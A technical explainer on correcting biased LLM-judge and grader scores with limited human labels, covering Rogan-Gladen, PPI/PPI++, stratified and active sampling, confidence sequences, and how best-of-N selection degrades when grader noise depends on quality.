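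Many researchers skip the correction if a judge agrees well with people. Arawjo simulated significance tests on raw judge scores and found too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scales, false positives were most likely when agreement was almost perfect. A likely reason is that a judge with little noise gives very precise averages, so even a small difference in its bias between two groups looks statistically significant.

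### Yes-or-no verdicts

When the judge only accepts or rejects each output, there is an older way to correct the average, which starts from the judge's two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of valid outputs that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of invalid outputs that it rejects. The judge accepts some outputs correctly and some by mistake, so

judged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

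Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose a judge recognises 96% of valid outputs but only 25% of invalid ones, and 80% of the outputs are valid. The judged rate is 0.96 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.918, so the judge reports that 91.8% are valid. The correction recovers the true rate:

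(0.918 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.168 / 0.21 = 0.80

Dividing by 0.21 also turns a one-point error in the judged rate into a 4.8-point error in the corrected rate. With 100 random labels, only about 20 are for invalid outputs, so the estimate of specificity could easily be off by 10 points, which would move the corrected rate by about 10 points. About one time in 25, the sensitivity estimated from the labels would be below 91.8%, and the formula would return a corrected rate above 100%.

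The table shows how accurate each method would be with verdicts on 10,000 outputs and trusted labels for 100 of them, using large-sample formulas.

| Method | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | 11.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 12.5 |
| Labels alone | 4.0 |
| PPI | 4.1 |
| PPI++ | 3.8 |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate can be less accurate than the raw verdicts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that epidemiologists have known this since at least 2003. The estimate's denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts valid and invalid outputs equally often. The correction's variance is proportional to 1 / J², so it rises steeply as the judge gets worse.

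Low values of J occur with real judges. In Fiedler's tests on exam questions, J ranged from 0.67 for Gemma 4 31B judging one model's maths answers to 0.09 for Mistral Large judging another model's biology answers. The 95% interval for the lowest value, −0.06 to 0.25, includes zero, so dividing by that estimate of J could give almost any result.

PPI++ avoids the division because it groups errors by verdict instead of by true value. In the example above, 83.7% of the outputs that the judge accepts are valid, and so are 39.0% of those it rejects. Weighting these by the judge's verdicts gives the true rate:

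0.918 × 0.837 + 0.082 × 0.390 = 0.80

The best value of λ is the difference between the two percentages, 0.45. Because this is below 0.5, plain PPI did slightly worse than the labels alone.

Chen and colleagues prove that with large random samples and a judge that does better than chance, PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, in which case the two are equal. For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance of any well-behaved estimator that uses only the verdicts and labels and makes no further assumptions. In simulations with 2,000 outputs and between 20 and 200 labels, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of plain PPI. When the judge correctly classified only 60% of valid outputs and 60% of invalid ones, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

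They also tested the methods on people's choices between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each of the three sets had 414 to 494 comparisons, and they used a random tenth as the labelled sample. Over 1,000 random splits, they checked how often each method's 90% interval contained the win rate calculated from all the human choices.

| Method | Coverage | Mean width of interval |
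|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | As low as 0% | Not comparable |
| Rogan-Gladen | 100% | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| PPI | Slightly above 90% | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 0.27 to 0.30 |

A win rate must lie between 0 and 1, so the Rogan-Gladen intervals ruled out very little. PPI++ doesn't look impressive here either. The ordinary formula, applied to 41 to 49 human labels alone, gives a 90% interval at most about 0.26 wide, so these judges seem to have saved few labels, if any.

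The Rogan-Gladen correction does have the practical advantage that its labelled set can differ from the set of interest in its mix of valid and invalid outputs, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, ask how much any correction of this kind could save. They consider yes-or-no scores, such as whether a model's answer is correct, with a random sample of trusted labels and an unlimited number of verdicts. They first prove that no unbiased estimator based only on the labels and verdicts can multiply the value of the labels by more than

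1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the verdicts and the true scores. PPI++ reaches this limit when there are many more verdicts than labels.

They then prove that r² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the true scores at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly. In that case, using the judge's verdicts can at most halve the number of labels a team needs, for example from 1,000 to 500.

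An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge rejects all 10 wrong answers but also 10 right ones. The judge makes as many mistakes as the model, so it agrees with the true scores 90% of the time. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the true scores is 0.44, so each label used with the judge is worth 1.8 labels without it. As the model gets closer to perfect, the factor for this kind of judge rises towards two but doesn't reach it.

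A judge that usually agrees with the true scores may still save few labels. The judge that recognised 96% of valid outputs and 25% of invalid ones agrees with the true scores 82% of the time, but its squared correlation with them is only 0.09. Using it with 100 labels therefore gives about the same precision as 110 labels alone. Dorner and colleagues show that for any level of agreement from 50% to just below 100%, there are cases in which a judge saves no labels.

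The researchers calculated the largest possible savings factor on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor stayed below two except when strong models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below two, especially on MMLU, and even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it judged.

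They also had Llama 3.1 405B report probabilities instead of plain verdicts. This increased the savings, but the savings factor stayed below two for models that were better or only slightly worse than the judge. It slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge. The proof for probabilities covers only PPI++, not every unbiased estimator.

The limit is looser when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the maximum factor is four instead of two. A program that tests code might find nearly every fault in code it couldn't have written, so it could save far more labels. The theorem also assumes that every output is equally likely to be labelled. Dorner and colleagues note that sampling separately within groups of outputs might do somewhat better. In their experiments with strong models, though, it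 rarely more than doubled the value of the labels compared with ordinary sampling within the same groups.

The theorem doesn't apply to the repair example, where the true values are times in minutes rather than yes-or-no scores. The grader in that example has a squared correlation of 0.80 with the true repair times, so PPI++ gives the same precision as using five times as many labels without the grader.

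## Deciding which outputs get a trusted label

A random sample puts most of its labels where they help least. In the repair example, 80% of randomly chosen changes come from the low band, where the gaps have a standard deviation of only 4 minutes, but most of the uncertainty in the corrected average comes from the high band. A team can get a more accurate average from the same number of labels by choosing which outputs to label, but the calculation then has to account for how the team chose them.

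### Dividing labels between bands

Suppose the team sorts all the outputs into bands by score and then picks outputs at random within each band. It can estimate the overall average from the mean gap in each band:

estimate = mean score of all outputs + sum over bands of (share × mean gap of the band's labels)

The shares come from the full set of outputs, so the estimate is unbiased however the team divides its labels, as long as every band gets some. The variance is

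variance = sum over bands of (share² × σ² / n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the gap in a band and n is the band's number of labels. One extra label in a band lowers the variance by about share² × σ² / n². If an extra label would help more in one band than in another, the team should move a label there. The best division therefore makes share × σ / n equal in every band, which gives

labels for a band = total labels × (share × σ) / (sum over bands of share × σ)

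Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper on sampling. The mean gap doesn't appear in the formula. If every high-band score were exactly 24 minutes too low, one label would be enough to measure the gap.

The table divides 200 labels between the bands of the repair example.

| Band | Share × σ | Simple random sample (expected) | Sampled by share | Neyman allocation |
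|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 | 160 | 160 | 91 |
| Middle | 0.15 × 12 = 1.8 | 30 | 30 | 52 |
| High | 0.05 × 40 = 2.0 | 10 | 10 | 57 |
| Standard error (minutes) | | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.49 |

A simple random sample would need about 600 labels to match the precision of 200 labels under Neyman allocation. These figures ignore the finite-population correction, the factor 1 − n / N in the variance, which would lower 0.49 only to 0.48.

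Sampling by share already helps, because every sample includes the high band. Its standard error is 0.76 minutes, the same as a simple random sample would have with the true calibration curve. Both methods remove the error caused by differences between the bands' mean gaps, leaving only the error from variation within bands.

Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall average, but other estimates may need a different allocation. To estimate all three band means equally precisely, the team would have to label in proportion to σ², with 182 labels in the high band and only 2 in the low band. The standard error of the overall average would then be 2.4 minutes, worse than with no grader at all. Neyman allocation is a reasonable compromise here because its 57 high-band labels give that band's mean a standard error of about 5 minutes, compared with 13 minutes for the 10 high-band labels in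 a typical random sample.

### Giving each output its own chance

Bands are a special case of a more general method, in which each output has its own inclusion probability, the known chance that it gets a trusted label. The team then divides each measured gap by that probability:

estimate = mean score of all outputs + (1 / N) × sum over labelled outputs of (gap / inclusion probability)

An output with a 1% chance of selection counts 100 times when the team selects it and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once. The estimate is therefore unbiased as long as every output has some chance of selection. Survey statisticians call this inverse weighting the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, after a 1952 paper. When all outputs have the same chance of selection, it becomes the difference estimator.

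Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, derive the best probabilities for a fixed expected number of labels:

inclusion probability ∝ √(expected squared gap, given what is visible about the output)

This rule uses the typical size of the gap, whereas Neyman allocation uses only its spread. The two differ because independent selection leaves the number of labels in each band to chance. If the high band gets too many, its 24-minute mean gap counts too heavily. In the repair example, the best probabilities would give about 86, 53 and 61 labels on average and a standard error of 0.54 minutes. Correcting the scores for each band's mean gap first would bring the standard error back to 0.49.

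The team doesn't know the expected squared gap, so Zrnic and Candès train a second model on past labelled data to predict the absolute size of the gap. For yes-or-no questions, they instead use the first model's confidence. If that model gives one answer probability p, they set the uncertainty to twice the smaller of p and 1 − p.

Financial auditors have long used the simpler rule of sampling invoices in proportion to their book value. In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor counts through the dollars in a list of invoices and checks the invoice that each k-th dollar falls in. If k is 10,000, a $5,000 invoice has a 50% chance of selection, a $50 invoice has a 0.5% chance, and the auditor always checks invoices of $10,000 or more. If the $5,000 invoice is $500 too high, inverse weighting counts the error as $1,000.

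The same rule for a grader would make inclusion probabilities proportional to scores. It works best if the typical gap also grows in proportion to the score. This is only roughly true of the repair example, but the standard error would still be 0.56 minutes, close to the best possible 0.54, and the team wouldn't need to know anything about the gaps beforehand. Auditors know well that the rule is good at finding overstated invoices but is unlikely to select an invoice recorded far too low, and never selects one recorded at zero.

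### Ignoring the weights

A team that labels mostly high scores and then takes a plain average will get the wrong answer. When the 200 labels are assigned by Neyman allocation, the plain average of the gaps is 7.9 minutes instead of 1.3, so the estimated mean repair time is 25.4 minutes instead of 18.8.

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mistake can also reverse a comparison. In its example, two versions of a service each have proxy scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. A person checks every case that scores above 0.5 and only a small fraction of the rest.

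- In version A, the true value always equals the score, so the true mean is 0.5.
- In version B, cases with scores up to 0.5 have a true value of 1, and the others have a true value of 1 minus the score. The true mean is 0.625.

As the fraction of low scores checked approaches zero, the plain average of the checked cases approaches 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Even if the person checks 10% of the low scores, the averages are about 0.70 and 0.32. A, the worse version, looks much better than B, and further checks under the same rule make this wrong result look more certain. Dividing by the inclusion probabilities recovers the true means of 0.5 for A and 0.625 for B.

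Inverse weighting can't help if some outputs have no chance of selection. In the repair example, a team that never labels the low band and assumes the scores there are right will get an estimate 0.8 minutes too high, however many labels it collects in other bands. Ao and colleagues therefore require a minimum selection probability for every output.

Skipping an output is safe if its label can't affect the result. In one experiment, Ao and colleagues had four combinations of model and prompt classify 385 queries from bank customers, and wanted to find a combination within one percentage point of the most accurate. All four gave the same answer on 338 queries, so labeling those could not change the comparison. Random sampling from all the queries needed 222 labels on average, compared with 28 when sampling only from the 47 disagreements. Adapting the sampling as labels came in reduced this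 to 24. But those labels would be little use for estimating how accurate each combination is, because they leave the unanimous answers unchecked.

### How many labels these methods save

The reported savings in labels depend heavily on the baseline. Zrnic and Candès report that active inference can use over 80% fewer labels than a plain average. That figure includes the benefits of both using the model's predictions and choosing well what to label. In the repair example, Neyman allocation needs 200 labels, which is 92% fewer than the about 2,400 needed without a grader and 67% fewer than the about 600 needed by PPI on a random sample.

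In an earlier version of their paper, Ao and colleagues compared selective checking with uniform checking, using the same kind of correction for both. Selective checking reduced the total cost by 48% to 50% in simulations, where they controlled how the grader's errors varied.

Stratified PPI divides the outputs into groups and applies the PPI correction within each. Fisch and Maynez (2024) find in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* that it can give considerably narrower intervals than ordinary PPI. They expect this benefit when the grader's accuracy differs between groups.

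Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured the parts of this gain separately. They hid the labels in evaluations that people had already fully labelled, then revealed only those that each method selected. Three of the four datasets contained people's preferences between two answers. The fourth, AttributedQA, recorded whether cited evidence supported the answers of 19 question-answering systems. In the main tests, they revealed a quarter of the labels.

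On the preference data, dividing items into ten bands by score and sampling each band in proportion to its share of the items reduced the mean squared error by 7% to 38%, compared with random sampling that ignored scores. This method averages the human labels in each band and weights those averages by the bands' shares, without adding a correction to the scores. The best straight-line correction within each band would have reduced the error by only another 1% to 5% across all the datasets. The repair example shows why. If every change in a band has the same score, the band's mean score plus its mean gap equals its mean label, so PPI adds nothing.

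Dividing the labels unequally was riskier. Liu and colleagues adapted a rule from stratified PPI that predicts the spread in each band from the judge's probabilities. Compared with sampling by share, it reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, but the change ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. Its 250 labels were equivalent to about 400 sampled by share in the best case and only about 160 in the worst. On the preference data, the change ranged from a 7% reduction to a 4% increase.

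A version of active inference designed to withstand poor predictions of the grader's errors beat uniform sampling within the same procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the simple method of sampling ten bands by share for only four. That makes sampling by share a sensible default for a team that knows little about its grader's errors.

### What a wrong guess costs

The worst case in that experiment was a system for which the judge was overconfident. The judge gave nearly perfect scores to the answers in the top band, which implied that the human labels there would hardly vary, so the rule cut that band from 25 labels to 5. But people accepted only 77% of those answers, so the labels varied a lot. In the best case, the human labels did not vary within the judge's five lowest bands, so it was correct to move labels elsewhere.

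Liu and colleagues also altered the judges' probabilities directly. Making the probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 tests, and making them less extreme reduced it in 20. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) likewise reports that poor measures of uncertainty can make active inference noisy, with wide confidence intervals.

A formula gives the cost of guessing wrong. If a team divides its labels using a guess g for each band's standard deviation, when the true value is σ, then

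variance = (sum of share × g) × (sum of share × σ² / g) / total labels

The true σ is divided by the guess, so guessing far too low greatly increases the standard error. Mixing the chosen rule with uniform sampling helps protect against this by guaranteeing every output some chance of selection. Zrnic and Candès use an equal mixture by default when they choose labels one at a time. The table shows the standard error for 200 labels in the repair example when the team guesses correctly for the low and middle bands but may be wrong about the high band.

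| Guess for the high band (true value 40) | Neyman allocation | Half Neyman, half by share |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 0.84 |

A guess four times too low still does better than sampling by share, which has a standard error of 0.76. A guess of 2 minutes leaves only four labels in the high band and does worse than a simple random sample. The mixture loses little precision when the guess is good and prevents most of the loss when the guess is very bad.

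A team can estimate the spread from a pilot sample instead of relying on the grader's confidence. If the gaps follow a bell curve, ten labels in a band give its standard deviation to within about 24%. That is accurate enough, because guessing 30 minutes instead of 40 for the high band would barely change the standard error. Pilots are less reliable when a few very large gaps cause most of the variation, since ten labels will usually miss them.

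Counting pilot labels in the final estimate makes fuller use of the labeling budget but can bias the estimate. Suppose a band has a few very large positive gaps. If the pilot includes one, the band's spread looks large, so the team collects many more labels there, which dilute the unusual one. If the pilot misses them, the team collects few more labels, and the low pilot average keeps most of its influence. Averaged over many pilots, the estimate for the band is too low. Using only labels collected after the pilot avoids this bias but leaves fewer labels for the final estimate.

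Liu and colleagues reused pilot labels but moved the division based on those labels closer to one based on scores alone. Compared with using scores alone, this reduced the mean squared error for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight tests on preferences. The usual 95% intervals for the 19 systems contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, so a pilot can improve an estimate while making its stated uncertainty less trustworthy.

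### Stopping when the answer is precise enough

Teams often don't know in advance how many labels they need. They would like to check the interval after each label and stop when it is narrow enough, but an ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a sample size fixed beforehand. Checking repeatedly gives it many chances to be wrong, and a run of similar labels can make it look narrow too early. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each check, with, say, a 95% chance that they all contain the true value, so the team can stop at any check.

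*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, October 2026) introduces ATLAS, which combines confidence sequences with selective labelling. The paper mainly applies it to wildlife records from Kenya, where an automated classifier's mistakes can affect payments for conservation. The 33,403 submitted labels gave a biodiversity score of 8.16 before experts' corrections reduced it to 4.94. Mistaking cattle for a lion inflates the score far more than confusing two common species.

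ATLAS repeats these steps:

1. It groups the unchecked records by submitted label and, for the wildlife data, by camera station. It then predicts from earlier checks how experts would correct each group.
2. It picks a group with a probability that mixes its remaining size with its Neyman priority (remaining size times predicted standard deviation), and then picks a record from the group at random.
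3. An expert checks the record. ATLAS divides the difference between the result and the prediction by the selection probability, which gives a new unbiased estimate of the overall score.
4. It updates a pair of bets against every possible value of that score. If a value is correct, the bets against it are fair, so they are unlikely ever to win much. ATLAS rules out a value once either bet against it has multiplied its stake about 44 times.

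The remaining values form the interval. The chance that a fair bet ever grows 44-fold is at most 1 in 44, so the interval stays valid whenever the team stops. Bad predictions widen the interval but don't invalidate it.

The table gives the number of expert checks needed to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points, with 95.5% confidence. Except in the last row, the figures are medians over 100 runs.

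| Method | Kenya wildlife | CIFAR-10N (images) | ReImageNet (images) | CleanCoNLL (names in text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 603 | 790 | 1,394 | 281 |
| ATLAS with random selection | 814 | 980 | 1,539 | 293 |
| An earlier confidence sequence | 4,021 | 4,035 | 2,216 | 435 |
| Ordinary interval, fixed sample size | 1,481 | 1,434 | 748 | 119 |

Choosing which records to check saved 26% of the checks on the Kenya data but only 4% on CleanCoNLL. ATLAS with random selection already achieved most of the improvement over the earlier confidence sequence, so most of it came from the predictions and the better intervals. The ordinary interval needed fewer checks on two datasets, but the comparison favours it because it relies on a large-sample approximation and used the true variance, which a real team wouldn't know.

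Selection mattered more for measures that aren't simple averages. For biodiversity and four other such measures, ATLAS needed 36% to 71% fewer checks than it did with random selection.

Lin and colleagues also tried a method that uses a statistical model of the corrections to reduce the number of checks. It needed a median of 250 checks to estimate the Kenya biodiversity score to within 5%. Its intervals contained the true score at the moment of stopping in 96 of 100 runs, but they contained it at every check in only 71 runs, so a team that stopped at another time would have had no guarantee of the intended coverage.

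ATLAS corrects categories, such as species names. Like the betting test for correction curves, it could handle repair times only if the team capped them. Ao and colleagues give a confidence sequence for numerical scores between 0 and 1, but its width depends on the lowest inclusion probability allowed, because a rarely chosen case has a large weight. In one simulation with four options, their intervals were valid in all 1,000 runs, but after 2,000 rounds they were still too wide to identify the best option in any run.

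### Severe cases with low scores

All of these methods direct labels towards outputs that look uncertain or important. A severe fault that the grader scores as trivial looks like neither. If a share p of the low-score outputs are really severe, the chance that n random labels miss all of them is (1 − p)^n. A 95% chance of finding at least one therefore requires

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p), or roughly 3 / p

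| Severe cases among low-score outputs | Random low-score labels needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

In the comparison of GPT-4o with clinicians on suicide risk, clinicians saw high potential for harm in about 6% of the comparisons that GPT-4o hadn't rated as high-harm. At that rate, about 50 random labels would probably reveal the problem. Rarer failures are much harder to find. If 8 of the 8,000 low-band changes in the repair example hid a severe fault, a team would need to label about 2,500 of them for a 95% chance of finding one. (The table's figure is higher because it assumes a much larger set of outputs.)

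Neyman allocation makes such faults harder to find because it reduces the low band from 160 labels to 91. With 91 labels, the chance of finding at least one of the 8 faults is only about 9%. Finding none would be weak evidence of safety, because the 95% upper bound on the fault rate would still be 3.2%, or about 260 severe faults, which is more than half the number of changes in the high band.

These faults also change the best allocation. If each takes 2,000 minutes longer to repair than the grader estimated, the true standard deviation in the low band is about 63 minutes instead of 4, and Neyman allocation would put 93% of the labels there. But a pilot sample would almost certainly miss the faults and suggest putting most of the labels elsewhere.

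Because the score doesn't distinguish these faults from trivial ones, the team needs another source of information, such as user complaints, failed tests or a different kind of grader. Suppose a simple search finds 400 low-band changes that affect passwords or payments, and 6 of the 8 severe faults are among them. Labeling about 160 of those 400 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one severe fault. The other 7,600 changes still need some chance of selection, because they contain the other two severe faults.

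## Picking the highest-scoring output when noise depends on quality

In best-of-N selection, a team draws N outputs for the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The result depends on how good the top-scoring outputs really are, so hidden faults among low-scoring outputs matter less. Drawing more candidates usually helps, but with some kinds of grader error, the selected output gets worse as N grows and can end up worse than one picked at random.

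### The best-of-N formula

Let u be an output's score quantile, meaning the share of outputs for that prompt that score lower, and let Q(u) be the mean true value at that quantile. Q is the calibration curve with quantiles in place of scores on the horizontal axis. An output at quantile u wins if the other N − 1 outputs all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1), and any of the N outputs can be the winner. The winner's expected true value is therefore

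V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

With N = 1, this is the plain average. As N grows, more of the weight falls on the highest scores. With 10 candidates, 65% of selected outputs come from the top 10% of scores, and with 100 candidates, 63% come from the top 1%.

In the repair example, suppose a team looks at N code changes and sends the one with the highest estimated repair time to its most experienced developer. Q is 9 minutes up to quantile 0.80, 46 up to 0.95 and 94 above that, so

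V(N) = 9 × 0.80^N + 46 × (0.95^N − 0.80^N) + 94 × (1 − 0.95^N)

This gives 18.8 minutes for N = 1, 61 for N = 10 and 90 for N = 50. With 10 changes, the grader underestimates the winner by 12.5 minutes on average, but it underestimates all changes by an average of only 1.3 minutes. A correction measured on random changes is therefore much too small for winners. Although the noise is widest in the high band, selection still finds the long repairs because the mean true value keeps rising with the score. Uneven noise is more dangerous for selection when it depends on the true value.

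The formula uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling them doesn't change which output is selected. A correction can improve selection only by changing that order, for example by using length as well as the score.

*Whether or Where?* also gives the gain from drawing one more output:

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N × (1 − u) dQ(u)

A new output matters only if it beats the current winner. The factor u^N × (1 − u) is the chance that the current winner lies below quantile u and the new output above it, and the gain is the resulting change in Q. If Q never falls, no gain is negative, so V(N) never falls either. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(N) does the same, and a team can stop at the first N where another output doesn't help.

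The factor is largest at u = N / (N + 1), so a downturn near the 99th percentile matters most at around N = 99. A defect confined to the top 0.1% of scores can change V(10) by at most 1% of the range of true values, but V(1,000) by up to 63%. Such a defect would hardly affect an average measure of the grader's accuracy.

### Normal, Laplace and heavy-tailed errors

*Whether or Where?* analyzes the highest scores when true values have fixed limits and each score is the true value plus an independent error. An extreme score could come from a high true value or a large error, and which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

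Suppose half the outputs are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. A good output needs an error of s − 1 to reach a score of s, while a bad one needs an error of s. If p is the density of the errors, then

odds that an output with score s is good = p(s − 1) / p(s)

The table gives the chance that an output is good under three error distributions: normal with a standard deviation of 1, Laplace with a scale of 1, and Student's t with three degrees of freedom. The Laplace distribution's tails shrink exponentially. The t distribution is bell-shaped, with heavy tails that get heavier with fewer degrees of freedom.

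| Score | Normal | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that a score of 10 almost certainly belongs to a good output. V(N) therefore keeps rising slowly towards the highest true value. With Laplace errors, each extra unit of error reduces the density by the same factor, so scores above 1 give no further information about quality and V(N) levels off.

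With heavy tails, errors of 99 and 100 are almost equally likely, so a score of 100 is weak evidence of quality, and V(N) eventually returns to the average of all outputs as N grows. A moderate N does better than that, so some finite N must be best. The best N is 11 in the t example, 5 with one degree of freedom, and between 22 and 24 with five. Tripling the noise hardly changes these numbers.

Normal and Laplace errors both have log-concave densities, which means that the logarithm of the density never curves upwards. The paper proves that with such errors Q can't fall, whatever the mix of true values. For any other error density that meets the paper's mild smoothness conditions, some mix of two true values makes Q fall somewhere.

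Even a small share of heavy-tailed errors among otherwise normal ones eventually brings V(N) back to the average as N grows. If one output in 10,000 gets such an error, tests with 32 candidates would almost certainly not reveal it, and no test up to a given N can rule out a fall at a larger N.

These results are less useful when true values have no practical limit, as with the cost of a fault, because an extreme score may then reflect an extreme true value. They also don't apply directly to a judge that scores from 1 to 10. With many candidates, several will get a 10, and if the team picks among them at random, V(N) approaches the average true value of outputs scored 10.

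### When bad outputs are noisier than good ones

So far the errors have had the same spread for good and bad outputs. Suppose instead that good outputs have a true value of 1 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, while bad ones have a true value of 0 and noise of 2. The two types are equally common. The log-odds that an output with score s is good are

log-odds = log 2 − (s − 1)² / 2 + s² / 8

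| Score | Chance that the output is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 4 | 14% |

The chance peaks at 70%, at a score of about 1.3, and drops below 50% at about 2.85. Only 5.5% of outputs score higher than that, but they soon dominate the selection. Putting the whole curve into the best-of-N formula gives:

| Candidates (N) | Chance that the winner is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
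| 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 4 | 58% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 16 | 40% |
| 64 | 16% |
| 256 | 3% |

With eight candidates, the team would do about as well choosing at random as taking the highest-scoring output. Yet a test on pairs would make the grader look weak but useful, because it scores a randomly chosen good output above a randomly chosen bad one 67% of the time.

This is an instance of the result from *Whether or Where?* mentioned earlier, that the true value with the widest noise wins in the end. To see why, take the log of the chance of seeing score s from an output with true value y and noise σ:

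−s² / (2σ²) + s × y / σ² + terms that don't grow with s

The true value appears only in the second term, which grows in proportion to s. The first term depends only on the noise and grows with s², so at extreme scores it outweighs any difference in quality. If the good outputs were the noisier ones, almost all extreme scores would come from good outputs, and selection would work very well.

Scores for bad outputs could well be noisier in practice, because there are many ways to be wrong and only some of them fool a grader. The judge that Zhu tested showed a similar pattern on a yes-or-no scale, making nearly all its mistakes on checklist points that the answers lacked.

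A correction curve would help in the two-type case because it would change how the scores rank outputs. With plenty of labels, isotonic regression would give the same estimate to every score above about 0.4. Picking at random among those outputs would yield a good one 63% of the time, even with very many candidates. A curve that is allowed to fall as scores rise would favour outputs with scores near 1.3, and the share of good picks would approach 70%. Both curves beat using the raw scores with the best possible N, but a team needs enough labels at high scores to find where quality starts to fall.

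### Evidence from simulations and real graders

*Whether or Where?* includes simulations that match the theory, with up to 512 candidates and 20,000 repetitions for each setting. With normal errors, quality kept rising, and with Laplace errors it did not reliably fall. With t-distributed errors of between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, quality eventually fell at every correlation tested, from 0.5 to 0.95. A higher correlation only delayed and reduced the fall. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best number of candidates from 12 to 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true value.

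Twelve further simulations had noise that depended on an output's true quality. When the worst outputs had the noisiest scores, the quality of the chosen output fell in four of six settings as N, the number of outputs to choose from, grew. In the most extreme setting, quality peaked at N = 4 and was below the average of all outputs by N = 512. In one of those four settings, the scores still ordered 83% of pairs correctly. When the best outputs had the noisiest scores, quality kept rising in all six settings.

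Evidence from real reward models is weaker. The researchers had a language model write 256 answers to each of 500 competition maths problems and 1,319 easier ones, then scored the answers with four reward models. When the reward models were given both question and answer, accuracy did not reliably fall for any of them as N grew. It did for one of them, Tulu-3 8B, when the model was given only the answers to the competition problems. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 points lower by N = 256. The fall disappeared when the researchers put a placeholder where the question would have been, so the unfamiliar message format may have been part of the cause.

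The researchers also used PPE, a public collection with 32 answers to each prompt from four language models. It covers maths, science, general knowledge, instruction following and a Python programming task called MBPP+. They tested 13 learned reward models on these five tasks, which gave 65 combinations of task and reward model. For each combination, they calculated the tail excess, which is the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring answers minus the share among all 32.

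The tail excess was negative for six of the 13 reward models on MBPP+, the code task, and for none on the other four tasks. With Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct one about 17 percentage points less often than picking at random. With Nemotron-340B, a much larger model, the drop was about 8 points.

Incorrect programs with top scores tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to describe the main function, but less likely to include examples or checks.

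These failures are less subtle than the one in the two-type example. The six reward models ordered only 39% to 54% of program pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Four of them did best with N = 1, meaning no selection. Only one, Eurus-RM-7B, showed a statistically clear rise and fall, peaking at N = 2 and losing 6 points by N = 32. The study shows that some reward models rank programs poorly, but it gives little evidence of graders that rank well overall and fail only among the highest-scoring outputs. The collection's answers come from 2024 models such as GPT-4o mini, and 32 candidates are too few to reveal rarer failures.

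The tail excess also depends on which model wrote the outputs. For Eurus on the code task, the excess was +13 points for programs by Llama 3 8B and −13 points for those by Claude 3 Haiku. A team should measure the excess on outputs from the model it plans to use.

### Limiting the number of candidates

The simplest remedy is to cap N. The researchers split the prompts in two and calculated the tail excess on one half. If it was negative, they chose the N with the best results on that half. Otherwise, they kept N = 32. They measured accuracy on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the test.

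The cap raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points on average over all 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points in the six with a negative tail excess. The gain remained statistically significant in four of the six after correcting for multiple tests.

The tail excess was good at predicting where a cap would help. Given one case with a clear gain and one without, it would identify the one with the gain 98% of the time. Rank accuracy, the share of pairs in the correct order, would do so 97% of the time. Only 9 of the 130 cases had a clear gain, so the difference could easily be chance. Unlike rank accuracy, the tail excess also shows which values of N are at risk.

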